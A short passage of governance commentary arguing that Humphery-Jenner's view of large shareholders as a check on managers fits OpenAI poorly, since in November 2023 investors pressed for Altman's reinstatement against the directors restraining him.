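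Humphery-Jenner's view of investors fits OpenAI less well. He treats pressure from large shareholders as a restraint on managers, which is reasonable when the danger is a chief executive who wastes shareholders' money. In November 2023, however, the investors pressed for the chief executive's return, against directors who were trying to restrain him. If OpenAI had given its investors votes in proportion to their money, as Humphery-Jenner would prefer for an ordinary company, Altman would probably have been harder to dismiss.
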